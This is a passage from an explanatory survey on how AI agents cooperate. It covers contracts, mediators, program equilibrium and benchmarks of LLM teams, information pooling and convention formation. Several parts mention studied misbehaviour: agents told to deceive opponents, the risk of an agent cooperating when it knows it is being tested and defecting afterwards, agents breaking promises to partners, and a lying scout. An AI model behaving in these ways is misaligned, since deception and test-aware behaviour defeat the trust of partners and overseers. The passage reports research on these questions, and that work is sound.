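Contracts also let one party pay another to do something it would otherwise have no reason to do. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a player can either earn 1 for itself or earn nothing and bring the other player 10. If the other player commits to paying 5 for the second option, both end up with 5. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can solve many such problems by bargaining, provided that bargaining and enforcement are cheap.

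Both sides usually have to agree to the contract. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not follow when players can only make one-sided promises to pay. Even when a good contract is on offer, there is an equilibrium in which everyone rejects it and defects.

### A mediator that acts for both sides

A mediator, in game theory, is a third party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. It announces its plan in advance, and nobody is obliged to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the following plan is enough:

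| Who delegates | What the mediator does | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Cooperates for both | 2, 2 |
| Only A, and B defects | Defects for A | 1, 1 |
| Only A, and B cooperates | Defects for A | 3, 0 |
| Neither | Nothing | As in the ordinary game |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too but only 1 by defecting independently. If B acts independently, A gets the same by delegating as by defecting. So delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better. The mediator doesn't need to collect fines. But both players must trust it to follow its plan, and they must be unable to take back control at the last moment.

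### Courts, escrow and states

The nearest human counterpart to the first mechanism is a legal contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, because each party's promise to honour the contract depends on the other's. If one party breaks the contract, a court can order compensation.

Courts are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. If a defector has to pay *t* only with probability *q*, the contract deters defection only when *qt* is more than 1. At *t* = 1.5, the court must make defectors pay more than two thirds of the time. Victims will sue only if the expected award exceeds the cost of suing, which rules out many small claims. A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of enforcement, but only if the defector can afford it.

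Escrow removes the need to collect the money afterwards. A buyer pays a third party, which pays the seller once the goods arrive. This resembles a mediator, since both sides hand part of the exchange over to the third party. The service charges a fee and ties up the buyer's money, and someone must still decide whether the goods are what the seller promised.

Courts and escrow services ultimately depend on a state that can seize property. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that agreements are worth little without a power strong enough to enforce them. Citizens pay for that power in taxes and risk that the state will use it against them. States have no comparable authority above them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a partial substitute, which is to link one negotiation to others, as governments do in World Trade Organization talks. A government that breaks one agreement then risks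 losing the benefits of the rest.

### Two programs that read each other

Software may be able to make commitments without an outside enforcer. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a computer program to act for them. Because one program can read another's text, each player could submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

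If both players submit it, the texts match and both programs cooperate. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1 instead of 2. Neither player gains by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same rule had already appeared in work by Preston McAfee in 1984, John Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

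The rule is fragile because it compares the programs' text and ignores their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment is enough to make two such programs defect, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. If two communities wrote the rule in slightly different ways, their programs would always defect against each other.

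### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

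Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The explanation relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that whenever a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of P, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can establish this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

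FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits programs that always cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that small changes to these programs can have surprising results. They left open what happens when a cautious program, which defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem for one proof system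 and checked the answer by computer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the trusting program cooperates.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε* and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and every program above it copies that choice.

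The program resembles tit-for-tat, but it responds to the opponent's move in the simulation instead of the previous round. An opponent does worse by always defecting than by cooperating if *ε* is below one half, the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so new simulations can start faster than old ones end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes programs that share a sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation they run, so the process always ends. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

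### Why a neural network is hard to read

A language model's file consists of billions of numbers, called weights, with very little of the "if" and "otherwise" logic of an ordinary program. If the weights were published, another agent could run the model but could not read from them what it will do in a particular situation. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and everything else in its context, so a partner would need to see those too and be sure they were the ones in use.

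Partial information about an agent helps only if it reveals how the agent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can switch to any action without changing what the other observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, knowing which company built an agent is not enough to secure cooperation if its principal can secretly tell it to defect.

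Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, but an agent that can tell a test from a real encounter could cooperate in the test and defect afterwards.

### Language models that write and read strategies

One way round the problem is to have a language model write an ordinary program that plays for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

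Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten-round game, the agents could read their opponent's code and rewrite their own. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. At first, many programs analysed the opponent's code while playing, but later ones mostly responded to the opponent's past moves, as tit-for-tat does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated competition between the three types of agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

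Strategies can also be written in plain language and interpreted by a model. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament of nine such strategies. One player at a time received 60 units to share equally or keep, and Claude Opus 4.6 applied that player's strategy after reading the other's. Sharing only with those who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping. Two other models agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the results did not depend much on which model read the strategies.

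This is a clear improvement on a 2013 tournament, which Glass also describes, where programs could read each other's code but the top three did not use it and played at random. Plain language avoids the fragility of comparing texts, since a reworded strategy still means the same thing, but it requires judgement. When two players would each share only if the other would, the rules allow them to both share or both keep, and the model happened to choose sharing. The players also could not depart from their written strategies, because the model made every decision for them.

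### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested contracts and mediators alongside repetition and reputation. It used six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had it play against itself and all the others. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

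The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Both do well at 5, but each gains by going one lower than the other, which leads them down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

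Each round of the repeated games had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds. The reputation games had the same chance of continuing, but partners changed every round. In one version, players saw their partner's past games, and in a fuller version they also saw the past games of that partner's earlier partners. In the mediator and contract games, every model proposed a mediator or contract, all the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

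The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% corresponds to everyone defecting and 100% to everyone cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these figures are also the cooperation rates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
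| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Most of the 10% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time.

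Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% to 41% when partners changed, even though the chance of another round stayed the same. The models defected against 80 to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs. A fuller record should in theory help players tell justified defections from selfish ones, but it reduced cooperation further.

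Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, where a player cannot retaliate against one free rider without hurting the rest of the group. In this game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. A group needs only one good proposal, and players nearly always accepted the winning one. Mediators did less well, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when they would have gained by it.

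A contract can raise the group's total and still leave one party worse off. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a payoff of 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 each player gets if everyone defects, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone cooperates. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also found it sometimes too generous. In the stag hunt, contracts raised the average payoff less than any other mechanism did, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned about as much with them as without. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

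The researchers then simulated users who gradually switched to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, this switching eliminated cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, cooperation rose to 98%, and with mediators or contracts it rose to 100%. In the public goods game, cooperation under repetition rose from 33% to 99%. Selection favoured cooperation because the mechanisms made it profitable, whereas in Willis and colleagues' large anonymous groups, selfish strategies earned more and spread. The simulation needed fixed pairings, which reputation doesn't produce, so it did not cover reputation.

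### Who would enforce an agreement between agents

In *CoopEval*, enforcement was perfect and free because the software that ran the games also moved the points. Agents outside the laboratory would need someone to enforce their contracts. An agent has no property to seize, so an ordinary contract has to bind its principal, and a court has to accept that the agent was entitled to sign on the principal's behalf. This may work for a large purchase, but no one will go to court over an agent that took slightly too much of a shared computing budget.

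For small, frequent dealings, a platform could hold deposits and pay them out automatically. In the standard game, a deposit slightly above 1 would deter defection. Companies already run marketplaces and payment systems that could do this, and smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, could do it without a company in charge. Both can act only on what they can check, and software can easily check whether a payment arrived but not whether a research report is honest or code is well designed. A platform's owner may also favour one side or change the rules, so the parties have to trust the owner instead of each other.

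### Commitment and threats

Players who can make binding promises can also make more credible threats. Tennenholtz's identical-program rule is a threat to defect against anyone who submits a different program. He proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The results can therefore be as unequal as in repeated games. For example, A may always cooperate while B defects a third of the time, because any other program would leave A with a payoff of at most 1.

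Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10 units, or both get nothing. If A visibly commits to accepting no less than 7, B does best to take 3. But if B has already committed to refusing anything under 5, and A knows this, A does best to offer 5. So each has a reason to commit first. If both commit to demanding 7 before seeing the other's commitment, they get nothing, though both would have preferred an even split. More reliable commitment makes this failure worse, because neither can back down.

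Contracts and mediators offer some protection against such threats, because in *CoopEval* each player could refuse the contract or mediator and play the ordinary game. That protection doesn't extend to outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work on shops that promise to match any competitor's lower price. This promise can hurt customers, because a rival gains little by cutting prices, and every shop may then do best by charging what a monopolist would.

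## Dividing work and pooling knowledge under a shared goal

Contracts, reputations and threats deter partners who would gain by cheating, so a team whose members all want the same result should not need them. The worker agents that coding software starts on a single job form such a team. They can still fail, because a shared goal doesn't settle who should do what or give any member the knowledge the others have.

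### Two equally good conventions

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road in a place with no traffic rules. Each driver steers to their own left or right, and they pass safely only if both choose the same side.

| | B steers left | B steers right |
|---|---|---|
| **A steers left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A steers right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, and neither is better than the other. The drivers want the same thing, but if each picks a side at random, they collide half the time. More options make matching harder. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time.

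People do far better than that, because many choose 1, 50 or 100. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and each player expects them to stand out to the other too.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from a 2010 experiment in which about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham tried to match one another's answers. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on cultural associations. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner because the researchers had shuffled the order, so the partner might see a different option first. Asking the models for the option most culturally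 relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above, so they had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it unprompted.

Dividing work poses the opposite problem, because the players have to choose differently. If *n* agents each pick one of *n* jobs at random, the probability that every job gets done is *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which is 50% for two agents, 22% for three and 0.04% for ten. Agents that reason alike may do even worse by all picking the same job, much as most of Anthropic's agents picked the same branch name. People usually differ in ways that settle who does what. For example, the person who speaks French makes the call to Paris. Identical agents need another way to divide the jobs, such as assigned roles or a forum where one agent can claim a job before the others start on it.

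### What a larger team gains and loses

Adam Smith reported in 1776 that ten workers who divided up the making of pins could produce 48,000 a day, while a single untrained worker might not make 20. Part of the gain came from practice at one task. Copies of a model start with the same skills and may remember nothing afterwards, so they gain less from practice. They benefit mainly because the work gets done faster and each agent can use its limited context for one part of the problem.

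Dividing work requires communication. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, or 45 in a team of ten and 3,160 in a team of 80. Suppose each member adds 10 units of output and each pair uses up 1 unit by talking. Ten members then produce 100 − 45 = 55 units, and no other size does better. Twenty members produce 10 units, and 21 produce nothing. The software engineer Fred Brooks described this effect in practice in 1975, when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Organisations reduce the number of links by putting someone in charge. Eighty people who report to one coordinator need only 80 links, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck.

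*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same pattern among AI agents. As agents were added, performance rose to a peak and then fell, while the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models read and write) grew with the square of team size. The best team size depended on the task. On algebra and formal logic questions, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 27% lower with eight agents than with one.

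Human teams also lose effort. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that eight people pulling on a rope each exerted only about half the force of one person pulling alone. Some of the loss came from pulling at different moments. But in 1979, Bibb Latané and colleagues showed that people who merely believed that five others were shouting with them made about three quarters as much noise as when they thought they were alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing, a form of free riding. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that it appears where members share responsibility and nobody can identify who let the team down. An AI agent doesn't get tired, so it has less reason to loaf unless its training or instructions reward it for doing less.

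### When another agent helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. Some teams worked without communicating, some discussed the task as equals, some had a coordinator, and some had both a coordinator and direct discussion. A later version of the study added software engineering and command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260 combinations of model, team and task. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how far the best and worst kinds of team differed from it, as a percentage of that rate.

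| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The effect of using a team was close to zero when averaged over all tasks and kinds of team. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. But the steps in the planning tasks depend on one another. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and build it in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to separate agents, although only the building needed to be done separately, and used much of its budget on messages about these jobs.

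Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordinating still takes effort. This threshold is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Teams that discussed the task as equals were also an exception on the office tasks. Overall, teams failed at tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The paper also reports that agents working without communication "amplified" errors 17.2 times, a figure that estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures rather than the rate of failed tasks.

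Matching the budgets makes the comparison fair, but it also removes one reason for using a team. A firm in a hurry may pay for ten agents to finish in an hour a job that would take one agent a day. Single agents have also improved since these tests, in which the best models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 45% rule holds, teams now help less on tasks of this difficulty, though they may still help on harder ones.

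### Two programmers on the same code

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and exchanged messages. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that had to add both features. On a smaller and evidently easier set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, by contrast, usually benefit from more members. However, they tested no humans, and Brooks's observation suggests that human programmers have a similar problem.

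Letting the agents talk reduced clashing edits but didn't make success more likely. Agents often agreed on who would change which lines but never discussed what the new code should do. In one case, they kept to their own lines but used incompatible values. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the main cause of each. In 42%, an agent had announced its plan and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents left questions unanswered or didn't pass on important information. Pairs that began with a plan clashed in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest, though better pairs may have been more likely to plan.

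In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which they tested on pairs of requests from different users. When the two pieces of code had to fit together, one agent with both requests succeeded 86% of the time, while two agents working simultaneously succeeded 57% of the time. A message channel raised the pair's success rate to 63%, but letting one agent finish before the other began raised it to 77%, because the later agent could read the finished code instead of predicting what its partner would write. However, taking turns gives up the speed that a team was supposed to provide, and it would hardly be practical for a hundred agents.

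### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Searching for security flaws is better suited to a team, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to search 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this team with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The results are for Claude Mythos Preview:

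| | Team with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

The team found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents were confined to core directories. About half the flaws the team found were outside those directories. If only flaws inside them count, the team used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' figure. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the team's advantage came from communication and how much from being free to search easier places. A fairer test would also let the independent agents choose where to search.

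The team divided its work without anyone assigning roles. Agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would do well to use both methods. The number of flaws found also depended heavily on the model. A team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

### Eighty agents building a game

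Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game whose parts depend on one another. It measured how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared program, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly on the first measure, especially in large teams. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but did so by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared code.

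Keeping to one's own files can be a sensible way to divide work. Human programmers also split large programs into modules with separate owners, so that fewer people have to talk to one another. But somebody must then decide how the modules fit together and whether the whole program is any good. The teams' games were all bad, with baffling controls and speeds that didn't suit human players. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, so better coordination alone would not have fixed it.

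Giving the agents roles, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the clarity of roles matters. Agents coped well with precise roles, which they followed, and with very vague ones, which left them free to adapt. They did worst with partly specified roles, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their instructions.

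### Many agents with one opinion

A team can also have several agents answer the same question and vote. Among people, this works when their mistakes are independent. In that case, if three people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one person's answer.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express this as an effective team size. If *ρ* measures how strongly the answers of *N* agents agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones, the team is worth

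*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. At *ρ* = 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. Bertalanič and Fortuna let up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, see and revise one another's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents had an effective size of about 1.2. On mathematics problems, the figure was about 1.8 with discussion and 6 when each agent reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others'.

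The agents' answers often improved during discussion. But in teams of identical models, most of the improvement also occurred when agents reread their own answers or saw irrelevant answers to other questions, so that part came from trying again. Mixing models from different developers was the only change that raised the limit on team performance. The comparison with rope-pulling is an analogy, because Ringelmann's workers pulled less hard in a group, whereas these agents made as much effort as ever and produced the same answers.

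### Hidden profiles

Agents with different information should be more useful to one another than agents with the same information, if they share what they know. Psychologists test this with a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three jurors all know the same two facts that point to a suspect's guilt, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each juror sees two facts against the suspect and one in favour, so all three lean towards a guilty verdict, even though together they have three facts in favour and two against.

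Groups of people are bad at pooling what their members know. According to a meta-analysis of 65 studies cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when every member had all of it.

Arithmetic explains part of the problem. Suppose each juror has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. All three facts in the suspect's favour come up in only 2.7% of discussions. In a group of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88% of the time, but a fact that only one knows still comes up 30% of the time, so larger groups spend more of their time on what everybody already knew. Members may also keep quiet once a consensus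 seems to have formed.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave the same three tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In one task, a group of four must choose whether to evacuate a town's residents to a bridge, a tunnel or a hill. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does on its own. The other two members hold facts that together rule out the tunnel, so the hill is the correct choice. The table shows how often members chose correctly.

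| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| **GPT-4.1 agents** | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at drawing the right conclusion when they had all the facts, but worse at pooling facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks also differed between group sizes.

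In Anthropic's version, groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. A majority of the group voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would have scored 50%, so groups of most of the models did worse after discussion than they would have by chance. Mythos 5's result suggests that this weakness isn't necessarily permanent. Anthropic didn't test people on these tasks, and its figures aren't comparable with those from Li and colleagues, whose tasks were harder.

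The weakness is also fairly easy to fix. When Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Accuracy rose to 80% when each agent instead had to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and later sum up the evidence before voting. Simply asking agents to share everything was less effective. Adding one agent told to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score on the original three tasks from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

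A human committee could adopt the same procedure, but its members would need time to share everything they know, and some might have reasons to hold back. Agents with a shared goal have no such reasons and can read a long list of facts in seconds. Requiring agents to share everything becomes difficult only when each knows far more than the others can take in, as in a large software project.

### A source that lies

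When a team pools all its information, it also pools its errors. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect an unreliable source. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and could learn about the world only from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what the honest scouts said, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie.

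When the liar lied more often, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 and fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally came closer to the score of an ideal listener who ignores the liar as soon as contradictions expose it. This test also had no human comparison.

An agent does well on hidden profiles by believing a colleague who contradicts the apparent consensus, but does well on the scout test by ignoring one. Training a model to be more trusting or more sceptical in general would therefore improve one result and worsen the other. People have the same difficulty and deal with it partly through institutions. Lawyers can cross-examine a lone witness in court, and a scientific journal's reviewers can check an author's claims. Agents may need similar arrangements, because left to themselves they tend to judge a claim by who makes it. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a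 majority gradually overrode members with expert knowledge, and agents dropped plans that met the required standards when a supposed authority preferred something else.

### How a group settles on a convention

Following the majority helps a group settle on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, even though it is a bad way to find a hidden fact. In 2015 Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed how a convention can arise with nobody in charge. They paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face and rewarded them if they typed the same name for it. The players didn't know how large their group was, yet after repeated pairings with changing partners, everyone used the same name. When people played only with a few fixed neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network.

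*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeated the game with groups of 24 agents, which chose from ten letters. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five meetings but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the agents settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

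One letter was more likely to win even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M was ahead by the third meeting, and its lead then became self-reinforcing. Testing a single agent before it has met any others would not reveal this bias.

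Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may know the game from their training data and reproduce its familiar result. Ashery and colleagues answer in their *Reply* (2025) that different runs ended with different letters, which a memorised answer would not produce. That is a fair point about which letter wins, but a model could still have learned from its training data that players in such games should copy a successful choice, as people have learned from experience.

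A committed minority can change an established convention. In a human version of the game, a minority of about 25% was enough to make everyone else switch. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the existing convention was the one the model tended to choose. Someone who wanted to change how a population of agents behaves might therefore need very few agents of their own.

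### A thousand agents in agreement

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, looked for the largest group that could agree. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again, with no reward for agreeing and no memory of earlier rounds. In almost every model, the probability of choosing an option followed the formula

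*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

where *m* is the option's lead, as a share of the group, and *β* is what the researchers call the majority force. Suppose 60% of the group favour an option, so that *m* = 0.2. At *β* = 3, the next agent chooses it with probability 77%, and the majority grows. At *β* = 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the majority shrinks. Any *β* above 1 produces a lasting majority, but complete agreement requires about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, because in a large group somebody nearly always departs from the majority by chance.

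The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, which limited the size of group that could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with roughly 150 to 300 others.

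The comparison with Dunbar's number is weak because that number concerns relationships, which people have to build and remember, whereas each agent received a complete list of the others' choices. A stadium full of people might also agree on one of two colours if a screen showed the running totals. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show "a basic ingredient", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The experiment had no right answer, so it couldn't show whether the agents would also have agreed on a wrong one, though the hidden profile results suggest that many of them would have.

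People and agents may also have to settle on conventions together. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups that repeatedly described things to one another. A few agents helped people agree, because the agents adapted to human ways of speaking. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement became less stable. When agents made up most of the group, it agreed again, but on the agents' conventions.

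### Playing Dungeons & Dragons

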